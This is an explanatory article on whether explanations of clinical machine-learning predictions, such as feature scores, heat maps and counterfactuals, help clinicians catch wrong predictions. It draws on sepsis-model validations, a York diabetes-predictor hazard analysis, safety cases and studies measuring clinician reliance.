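# Explaining clinical machine-learning predictions to clinicians and patients as a safety measure, and whether it works

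## What it means to explain a clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses a patient's data, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to predict a diagnosis, a measurement or, most often, the risk of some event. In machine learning, a computer derives the model from past records instead of a programmer writing it. Many of these models are too large for anyone to read, and the field of explainable AI develops ways to show, beside a prediction, some account of why the model produced it. Hospitals and developers often count such an explanation as a mitigation, a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. They reason that a clinician who can see bad grounds for a prediction will override it.

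Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, presented two similar scenarios to ten emergency and intensive-care clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. One involved an unexpected cardiac arrest alarm. In the other, a patient arrives at an emergency department looking generally well and the doctor suspects nothing serious, but a model that ranks incoming patients by urgency from the first triage notes places the patient in the high-risk category. Sending the patient home could be a disaster if the model is right, but a false alarm would mean needless tests while somebody sicker waits. The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's data had driven the score, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially where the two disagreed. They also wanted something rather different, a way to justify their decision to patients and colleagues.

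### Why a good model can be wrong about this patient

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the known outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The hospital then applies the model to patients whose outcomes are not yet known. One widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model's second version combines 66 items from the patient's record, chosen from 900 candidates, into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. The score ranks patients by risk but does not give a percentage chance of sepsis. Each health system sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alert.

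Any threshold produces both false positives, which are alerts for patients who do not have, or will not develop, the condition, and false negatives, which are patients with the condition for whom no alert comes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both across 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals, while the model ran without any clinician seeing its scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 650 of these in time and missed 399. It also flagged 12.4% of the almost 31,000 stays without sepsis, which gave some 3,800 false positives, or about six for every true alert.

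Lowering the threshold would catch more sepsis but raise more false alarms. The same score can also mean different things in different health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Before reading any explanation, a clinician should therefore expect that such an alert is probably false. The explanation would have to help the clinician identify the minority of alerts that are true.

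None of this shows in the usual summary of a model's quality, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Boston AUC was a respectable 0.86 when calculated from the highest score in each stay. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what ward staff experience, it fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

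The model also performed differently across age groups, which the average did not show. It caught only 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34, compared with 67% among those over 69. The 35% is a rough figure because the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases. The model also wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. A doctor would need to worry about missed cases in younger patients and false alarms in older ones. Sparse data is a general cause of such problems. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that risk estimates are less certain for people who are poorly represented in the training records.

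A five-year risk of death of 30% means that the model's users should expect 30 of every 100 people with the same recorded characteristics to die within five years. They can't tell from this figure whether a particular patient will be one of the 30. The patient also belongs to many groups with different risks, and the group the model uses depends on which characteristics the developers chose to record. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

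Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much developers' choices matter. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the algorithm, the way of measuring the tumour, the hospital that supplied the records and the sample of patients, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. The models performed very well overall, with an average AUC above 0.9. But even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for the patient whose estimates varied most. With a 10% risk as the threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of these models led to a different decision from the majority. The figure was 12% with only 400 patients in each training set, so larger training sets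 hardly helped.

Any explanation is limited because it concerns only one model. It may correctly show which measurements pushed that model's estimate for a woman to 60%, but it would not reveal that an equally good model would have put her at 5%.

### Kinds of explanation, and whether they are true of the model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's overall behaviour. The doctor in the emergency department needs a local explanation of why the model made this prediction for this patient today. A global explanation, such as a chart of how predicted risk rises with age across all patients, is more useful to someone deciding whether the hospital should buy the model.

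There are six main kinds of local explanation. Feature scores divide a prediction among the patient's data items, and might show the doctor that a fast pulse accounts for most of the risk. A heat map colours the parts of an image, such as a chest X-ray, that most affected the prediction. A counterfactual is a small change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction. For example, the patient would have ranked as low risk with a pulse of 90 instead of 120. A prototype is a typical training case, or part of one, that the model compares with the new patient. Similar-case retrieval finds the stored cases that the model treats as closest to the new patient. Written explanations use a language model to put reasons into ordinary sentences.

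These explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose own calculation serves as its explanation, such as a short decision tree or a points score that a nurse could add up on paper. A decision tree with thousands of branches is not interpretable in practice because it is too large for a person to follow.

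An interpretable model may be less accurate than an opaque one. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, compared models that predict when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.92, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, reached 0.83. They chose the network and added post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. She also objects to explaining opaque models afterwards, arguing that an explanation that completely matched the model's calculation would replace the model, so any explanation of a model that is still needed must be wrong somewhere.

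Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that these explanations have value even though they are approximations. They argue that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, yet other people still rely on those reasons, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. This seems right, but it shows only that an approximation can be useful. It does not give doctors a way to tell a useful approximation from a misleading one, whereas they can at least question a colleague whose reasons sound odd.

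The relevant property of an explanation is its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the user believes it. Users can't detect the fault by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check it would not have needed an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the faithfulness of interpretable models also needs checking, and they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is instead of demanding perfection.

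Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Users would still do better with it, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. So if clinicians make better decisions with an explanation in an experiment, that does not prove the explanation is faithful. An explanation may also be perfectly faithful even though no clinician can use it.

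### Four purposes

The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) caricatures the standard argument for explaining medical models. Lipton complained that researchers had rushed to supply explanations without asking what purpose they served. Explanations can serve at least four purposes.

One use of explanations is debugging by developers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use went to the engineers who built the models. Organisations hesitated to show them to end users, partly because the explanations often clashed with what subject experts believed. Engineers can work through hundreds of cases with known outcomes and then repair the model. An emergency doctor has one patient, a few minutes and no known outcome to check against,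 so evidence that an explanation helps with debugging does not show that it helps at the bedside.

Explanations can also serve to persuade users to adopt a tool. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built a system to predict cerebral palsy in infants. For one infant, the system estimated a 76% risk, but the clinicians judged the risk to be low. The team was encouraged because the clinicians had considered the system's output even though they disagreed with it. One developer described explainability in the finished product as "how much clinicians trust the output of the AI". By that measure, the explanation would have succeeded whether or not the system was right about the child.

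US law treats explanation as a way to catch errors at the bedside. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restated its view of which kinds qualify for this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software should let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. This helps only if professionals carry out the review. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, saw no reason to click for an explanation if the predicted risk matched their own impression of the patient. That is one person's remark, and the habit is a sensible way to save time, but it means that nobody opens the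 explanation when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. False negatives from an alert system are even harder to catch this way, because without an alert there is usually no explanation on the screen.

The last purpose is respect for the patient, who has to consent to treatment and may be owed reasons for it. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They doubt that consent requires explaining how the model works, and compare an unexplained prediction with a diagnosis that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Either way, a patient could be owed an explanation even if it would not have changed the decision.

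Writers on the subject often conflate these purposes. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, puts fostering trust and letting clinicians audit a system's outputs under a single heading. An explanation that makes clinicians follow the model more often serves persuasion whether the prediction is right or wrong, but it defeats error-catching when the prediction is wrong. Error-catching is the purpose that matters for an explanation that a hospital counts as a safety measure. The standard from here on is therefore whether clinicians who see the explanation override more of the wrong predictions without also overriding more of the right ones.

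### Trust and reliance

That standard concerns what clinicians do, but many studies ask them how they feel. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the model will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, how far the model moves their decision. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift may follow a model they distrust because ignoring an alert feels riskier than obeying it.

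In their experiment, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with the model's prediction, then with an explanation as well. The explanation slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change their trust or reliance. Some of that increase may have come from doing the task for the third time. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect on reliance, but the result shows why a rise in confidence is poor evidence that an explanation has changed anyone's decisions.

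More reliance on a model is not always better. Suppose a sonographer estimates 24 weeks and the model estimates 28. If the true age is 27 weeks, the model is closer, so moving towards its estimate is appropriate reliance and keeping the estimate at 24 is under-reliance. If the true age is 25 weeks, the sonographer was closer, and moving towards 28 is over-reliance. Similarly, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review which argues that developers should aim for appropriate trust instead of the greatest possible trust. An explanation that pushed every clinician towards the model would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and one that pushed every clinician away from it would do the opposite.

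## Stating which harm the explanation should prevent

Over-reliance and under-reliance harm patients in different ways, and the severity depends on the disease and its treatment. Anyone who counts an explanation as a safety measure therefore has to name a particular harm and work out how the explanation would prevent it. A team at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary has done much of this work for a model that predicts complications of type 2 diabetes.

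### The York diabetes predictor

During a consultation, the York predictor labels a patient with type 2 diabetes as at high or low risk of a complication. The team first analysed a version that predicts hypertension (high blood pressure), which makes heart attacks and strokes more likely. The clinician sees the label together with feature scores, talks to the patient and decides whether to treat. The team intends the label as a second opinion that the clinician is free to disregard.

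The training data came from Connected Bradford, a database of patient records from the Bradford area in northern England. Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, describe more than 42,000 rows, one per patient visit, and over 14,000 features, such as test results. They kept 20 features that clinics recorded often. Typically, more than half of a feature's values were missing, because clinics recorded different things and some patients missed appointments. The team filled the gaps with estimates from another machine-learning model. This made training possible, but it hid the fact that those values were missing. A doctor might want to know that, since a patient may have missed a blood test because they were too ill to attend.

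The predictor's accuracy makes it sound better than it is. *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined four models into one that labelled about 95% of patients correctly. But one of the four, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), also reached 95%, with a kappa of zero. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, so the random forest had probably given everyone the more common label. The combined model's kappa was 0.22. Its accuracy and kappa imply that it recognised only about 15% of the patients with the rarer label.

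The true labels are also odd because they describe a patient's present condition at least as much as their future risk. The team counted patients as high risk if their blood pressure averaged more than 140/90 over seven days, which is already high blood pressure.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues name two hazards, or situations that could lead to harm. After a false positive, a patient may take drugs they do not need, with side effects that range from dizziness and a cough to angio-oedema, a dangerous swelling. After a false negative, the patient goes untreated and may have a heart attack or a stroke. Slides by Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues, *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*, rate the first hazard as severe and the second as catastrophic. Safety engineers usually combine severity with likelihood to decide whether a risk is tolerable. The York team could not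 estimate how likely an error was for each patient, so they looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage of development and use.

A gap in the training data can lead to a wrong treatment decision if people miss several chances to catch it. Suppose the database contains nobody from an ethnic group with a higher inherited risk of hypertension, so the model doesn't account for that risk. The developers miss the fault because their test records come from the same database. The hospital then tries the model on its usual patients and finds nothing wrong. Months later, a woman from the missing group comes to the clinic, the model labels her as low risk, and a clinician who had been inclined to treat her decides to wait.

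Partial gaps in health records also make predictions worse, and they affect some groups more than others. Researchers quoted in Penn LDI's *New APHA Book Warns Social Systems Are Driving Deepening Health Inequities* simulated missing data in real health records to mimic different levels of access to care. Predictions of hypertension and diabetes worsened more for Black patients than for white patients.

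### Hazard analysis with guidewords

The York team searched for such paths with a method based on HAZOP (hazard and operability study). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP as a structured form of team brainstorming from the 1960s. Chemical engineers, who used it first, would pick a flow, such as liquid moving through a pipe, and apply a list of guidewords to it, including "more", "less", "no", "early", "reverse" and "instead". For each guideword, analysts ask what the deviation would be, what could cause it, what harm it could do and what would mitigate it. In a pipe, "more" might mean too much pressure. The York team treated the training data as the flow, so "more" meant too many patients of one kind.

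Ryan Conmy and colleagues published six rows of their analysis, all about body mass index (BMI), the model's most influential feature. Under "no", the training data leave out an ethnic group, as in the example above. The team proposes an expert's review of the database, prototypes shown to the clinician, and discussion with the patient. Under "part of", some records lack a BMI, and the estimates that fill the gaps may distort predictions for patients with a very high or low BMI. The proposed mitigations are a less biased way of filling gaps, better recording in future, prototypes and patient discussion. "More" has two rows, one for a surplus of patients with a high BMI and one for a surplus from one ethnic group. The team proposes expert review, prototypes and patient discussion for both. "Early" covers BMI values that were out of date by the time of diagnosis, for which the team lists patient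 discussion but no form of model explanation. Under "instead", BMI is no longer the most influential feature for some patients, and the mitigations are showing the clinician the feature scores and talking to the patient.

All six rows include patient discussion, since it can bring in facts that the model never had, and five include some kind of explanation. But prototypes look like a weak remedy for the missing ethnic group, because they come from the training data, which has no patients from that group to show the clinician. At best, the clinician might notice that none of the cases resembles their patient. The records are also confidential, and the team is unsure whether anonymised versions would still be useful.

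In a second analysis, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, applied guidewords to the people and organisations around the predictor. Five of the seven published rows concern what the clinician receives or decides:

- The predictor performs inconsistently and misleads. The clinician should use the explanation, and follow patients over time to see how well the predictor does.
- The predictor gives a wrong label that affects the clinical decision. The mitigations are the explanation, follow-up and giving priority to clinical expertise.
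- The predictor gives a correct label but the clinician disagrees. The mitigations are the same three.
- A wrong label leads to the wrong treatment recommendation. The mitigations are patient discussion, the explanation and clinical expertise.
- The feature scores add "limited insight into the prediction". Only patient discussion and clinical expertise remain.

The last row is there because a feature may influence a high label and a low label to a similar degree. If BMI is the main influence on both labels, a chart that ranks BMI first does not help the clinician decide which label is right. Ryan and colleagues note that clinicians may choose not to use an explanation that is ambiguous in this way. They also worry that these mitigations lengthen consultations and leave the clinician to take the blame for the model's faults.

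The mitigations are the same whether the label is wrong or the clinician disputes a correct one. This is a problem because giving priority to clinical expertise is good advice only if the model is wrong, and the clinician doesn't know during the consultation whether it is. Follow-up comes too late for this patient. The remaining mitigation, the explanation, helps only if it looks different in the two situations.

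Disputes over correct labels also show that harm can occur when no component has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* recommends another method, systems-theoretic process analysis, for finding unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. A faithful explanation that leads a clinician to override a correct prediction would be such an interaction. Neither York analysis estimates how much any of the listed mitigations would reduce the risk.

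### What has to happen for an explanation to prevent harm

For an explanation to stop a wrong prediction from harming a patient, the error must leave a trace in the data or the model's calculation, and the explanation must show that trace. The clinician must then notice the trace, believe the prediction is wrong, and override it. Clinicians must also not override so many correct predictions that they do more harm than good. If each of the first five conditions held for 80% of the errors that had met the previous ones, the explanation would prevent only about a third of the errors.

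**The error leaves a trace.** *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on deliberately faulty models. In one case, the researchers added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. They confirmed the fault by adding the tag to other X-rays and checking that the model usually changed its answer to "pre-puberty". This error leaves a trace because the tag is in the image and the calculation depends on it. By contrast, suppose a York patient has a kidney disease that raises blood pressure, and none of the 20 features reflects it. Every feature score may be correct, but the scores cannot reveal the disease because it never entered the calculation.

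When Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for, heat maps of images containing the tag could reveal that a model relied on it. Heat maps were less effective when the model relied on a blurred background. Even reliance on the tag was hard to discover from images without one, because the explanations for the faulty model did not clearly differ from those for a sound model.

**The clinician notices.** The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts such as tags. No type of explanation was effective for detecting the fault among participants who weren't warned. Among those who were, the only effective method was a score for how much the model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.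 An explanation could therefore help users notice a tag, but only if they knew to look for it. The participants judged a whole model and had no patient in front of them, so the result applies only indirectly to clinicians.

Clinicians must also have a reason to look at an explanation, and a false low-risk label, like a missing alert, may not give them one. Ozturk (2025) points out in *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, which extends the York work to heart attacks, that such a label may never trigger a clinical review. If so, explanations protect patients least against the hazard that the York team rated as catastrophic.

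**The clinician believes that the prediction is wrong.** Suppose someone typed a BMI of 42 instead of 24, and the feature scores show that BMI accounts for most of a high-risk label. The clinician can see that the patient is slim and can check by weighing them. An unexpected feature is harder to interpret. Sodium was among the most influential features in Ozturk's heart-attack model. A clinician who sees sodium at the top of the chart might suspect an error or might assume that the model has found a real pattern in the records of 69,000 patients, and either could be true.

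Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. Their example is a model that predicts whether a maze has a way through. If it highlights a path, anyone can check the answer by tracing it. Feature scores describe how a model reached its answer but do not let the user check it, and people who notice something odd in the scores often explain it away. Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental comparisons. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but did equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, which may have biased the results toward their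 theory, and sepsis treatment was the only clinical task on the list. The argument still fits the York case, where a week of blood-pressure readings would verify the label directly and no set of feature scores could.

**The clinician overrides the prediction.** This is easy with the mistyped BMI, because the clinician can correct the record and prescribe nothing. But a clinician whom the explanation has convinced that a high-risk label is wrong may still prescribe, because a stroke in an untreated patient would be harder to defend than an unnecessary tablet. The explanation then has no effect on the patient's treatment.

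The analysis has to name the harm first because an explanation that helps clinicians catch wrong predictions can also lead them to reject correct ones. Ignoring labels that rest on an obvious typing error would discard few correct predictions. Distrusting every X-ray prediction whose heat map highlights a tag could discard many, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can suggest reliance on a tag even when the model does not rely on it. Suppose that a model is right about 90 patients and wrong about 10. An explanation that leads clinicians to override half of the wrong predictions and a tenth of the right ones prevents five errors and causes nine. That might still be worthwhile if it prevented five missed heart attacks and caused nine unnecessary prescriptions, but it would do serious harm if it prevented five unnecessary prescriptions and caused nine missed heart attacks.

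### A safety case for taking patients off ventilators

Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Two standards of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), DCB0129 and DCB0160, require health software to have a safety case and a hazard log, which records each hazard, its controls and the supporting evidence. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards do not define how explanations should count as evidence.

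Jia and colleagues built a partial safety case for their ventilator model. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they leave it in too long, the patient suffers discomfort and remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety case therefore requires the model to make a timely prediction of when the patient is ready to have the tube removed. A diagram divides this requirement into claims about each stage of development, each small enough to support with evidence. Explanations provide three pieces of that evidence.

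The team used an explanation to decide whether the training data should include patients whose breathing tube had to be put back within 48 hours, since doctors might have removed it too early. They trained one model with these failed removals and one without, then chose a test patient for whom the two models gave different predictions. The patient needed to stay on the ventilator, but the model trained with the failed removals predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. The team then estimated how much each training case had pushed that prediction towards or away from the right answer. Three of the 15 cases that pushed it furthest away were failed removals, and more of the influential failed removals pushed it away than towards. The team left these patients out. This was a sensible use of an explanation for debugging, although it rested on a single test patient.

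The team also averaged feature scores across the whole dataset. The highest were for the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration the ventilator was supplying, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, which agrees with published checklists for removing the breathing tube. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. These averages are decent evidence that the model generally relies on medically relevant data, but they can't show whether a particular prediction is right, because a model can weigh all the relevant factors and still reach the wrong answer.

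The remaining piece uses counterfactuals to test whether small changes in the data would reverse a prediction. For a 78-year-old woman, the model gave a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The smallest change the method found that would reverse this prediction involved five features. In one version, the score dropped to 0.44 when her breathing rate rose slightly, two pressure readings fell, the ventilator changed mode and she completed a trial of unaided breathing. Jia and colleagues take the need for five changes as a sign of robustness, but they acknowledge one patient is not enough to establish it.

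They conclude that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but cannot assure it by themselves. The safety case also needs evidence about data quality, software correctness and the model's overall performance, and often a clinical trial. Their own evidence is mostly about what developers can learn from explanations before a model is used. No clinician had used the model with patients, so the safety case could not show whether clinicians would notice a wrong prediction and override it.

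Later proposals have not closed this gap. Gigiu recommends adding explanations to NHS safety documents at five points, from the hazard log to monitoring after release, and uses a simulated sepsis alarm as an example. At one of these points, Gigiu calls for a review of whether clinicians can use and interpret the explanations, which is a weaker requirement than showing that the explanations help them catch errors. Ozturk treats explanation as a way to limit harm after a wrong prediction, not to prevent the prediction, and calls it a supportive measure instead of a complete mitigation. Yet Ozturk's safety case uses an analysis of feature scores to support the claim that clinicians can evaluate the model's outputs. The analysis shows that an explanation is available, but only an experiment with clinicians could show whether it helps them catch the model's mistakes.

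## Designing a test of whether the explanation helps

A suitable experiment has clinicians make decisions about patients under three conditions: without the model, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction and its explanation. Because an explanation always comes with a prediction, the prediction-only condition is needed to separate their effects.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, ran all three conditions with eight doctors, who chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. The doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units on average without the model, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose, and 0.89 with an explanation as well. The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but about half of it came with the recommendation alone, and the further gain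 from the explanation was small enough to be chance. If the study had compared only the first and last conditions, researchers would probably have credited the explanation with the improvement.

The no-model condition shows how hard the cases are. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes a test in which doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images, with invented AI diagnoses that were right for 18 images and wrong for three. When they saw the AI diagnoses, they did worse on those three images than on the others, but they had also done worse on them unaided. Without that baseline, the researchers might have attributed the whole difference to the wrong diagnoses.

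He and colleagues also tested whether the mere presence of an explanation was enough to help doctors. In a fourth condition, covering ten patients, they secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling which data items went with which scores. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. However, the researchers' measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so the result does not show how much worse the doses themselves were.

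### Including wrong predictions on purpose

If every prediction in a test is right, an explanation that makes clinicians follow the model blindly will get a perfect score. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, includes a randomised study of strep throat in which AI support improved the diagnoses of 121 healthcare providers. The AI's advice was meant to be correct in the experimental cases, so the study can't show what the providers would have done with wrong advice.

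A random sample of cases usually contains too few errors. If a model is right 85% of the time, 20 cases will include only three wrong predictions on average. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) therefore used invented AI results for 90 chest X-rays, 12 of them wrong. These labelled four patients with lung cancer "normal" and eight patients without cancer "abnormal". Without AI, five radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of their readings of those four cancers. When the AI results labelled the same X-rays "normal", the figure rose to 33.0%. The radiologists did better with AI on the cases where it was right, so a single average over all 90 would have mixed the benefit with the harm.

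Explanations are better tested on a real model's predictions, with a larger share of its mistakes than would normally occur. Invented predictions have no calculation behind them for an explanation to be faithful to. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) selected extra mistakes from a real model instead of training a worse one, whose errors and explanations would not have resembled those of an acceptable model. The extra mistakes make the model look less accurate than it is, which may lower participants' trust in it. They also mean that the overall test score does not apply to the hospital, so researchers should report behaviour on right and wrong predictions separately, then combine the two results, weighted by the model's accuracy in practice.

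All this assumes that somebody knows which predictions are wrong. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The professionals agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. With the model's help, their markings came closer to the original clinical labels, but the model was trained on labels of the same kind, so they may only have started labeling the way it did. The biopsies and CT scans in the X-ray study were a much more reliable standard.

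### When accuracy rises and error-catching falls

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. Clinicians who see only the prediction follow 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They make 765 correct decisions by following the model and 60 by overriding it, or 825 in total. Now suppose one explanation persuades clinicians to follow more of both the right and wrong predictions, while another raises doubts and makes them follow fewer of both.

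| What clinicians see | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 765 (90%) | 90 (60%) | 60 | 825 |
| With persuasive explanation | 816 (96%) | 114 (76%) | 36 | 852 |
| With doubt-raising explanation | 731 (86%) | 60 (40%) | 90 | 821 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most correct decisions, although clinicians catch 24 fewer wrong predictions than with the prediction alone. The doubt-raising explanation helps them catch 30 more, but they also reject 34 more right predictions, so they make four fewer correct decisions. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the persuasive explanation, even though it wanted a safety measure that helps clinicians catch wrong predictions.

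The general condition is simple. Let p be the share of predictions that are right. Suppose an explanation increases the share of wrong predictions that clinicians catch by G, but reduces the share of right predictions that they follow by L. Per prediction, it gains (1 − p) × G correct decisions and loses p × L. It breaks even when

G ÷ L = p ÷ (1 − p).

For a model that is right 85% of the time, the ratio on the right is 850 ÷ 150, or about 5.7. The doubt-raising explanation gains 20 percentage points and loses 4, a ratio of 5, so it falls just short. The required ratio would be 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so clinicians must be more selective in doubting a more accurate model.

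This treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following a wrong prediction does w times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is divided by w. The doubt-raising explanation does less harm than the prediction alone once w exceeds 34 ÷ 30, or about 1.1. The persuasive explanation prevents 51 rejections of right predictions but leads to 24 more wrong ones being followed, so it does more harm than the prediction alone once w exceeds 51 ÷ 24, or about 2.1. False positives and false negatives also need separate counts, because rejecting a correct high-risk label and following an incorrect low-risk one can both leave a sick patient untreated.

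*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment in which 240 lay people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The model was right about 75% of the cars. One group saw only its overall verdict, while another also saw written explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. The second group made more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%, but caught only 35.4% of the wrong verdicts, against 43.8%. The separate verdicts seem to account for most of that drop. Across all the groups, people caught 37.7% of the wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. Nobody judged the cars without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped people at all.

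Even the term "over-reliance" can mislead. In the invented example, clinicians who see only the prediction make 825 correct decisions but would make 850 if they always followed the model, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet 90 of their 175 mistakes come from following wrong predictions and 85 from rejecting right ones, which suggests they should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in the published literature. They propose measuring separately how much people lose by following the model too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by failing to tell when it is better than they are.

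The two explanations need different remedies. The doubt-raising explanation widens the gap between how often clinicians follow right and wrong predictions from 30 percentage points to 46, so they tell the two apart better, but they reject too many predictions overall. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the model is may correct mistaken beliefs about how often to follow it. The persuasive explanation narrows the gap to 20 points, and telling clinicians the model's accuracy would not fix that.

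### Measuring reliance

Clinicians can also follow a prediction part of the way when it is a number, such as a dose. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate).

Suppose a doctor plans to give 20 units of insulin, sees a recommendation of 30, and settles on 26. The weight of advice is (20 − 26) ÷ (20 − 30), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the doctor kept the original dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the model's figure. A negative value means the doctor moved away from the recommendation, and a value above 1 means the doctor went past it. When the doctor's first estimate is close to the recommendation, small changes can produce extreme scores. A doctor who moves from 29 units to 27 after seeing a recommendation of 30 gets a score of −2, so researchers usually leave such cases out.

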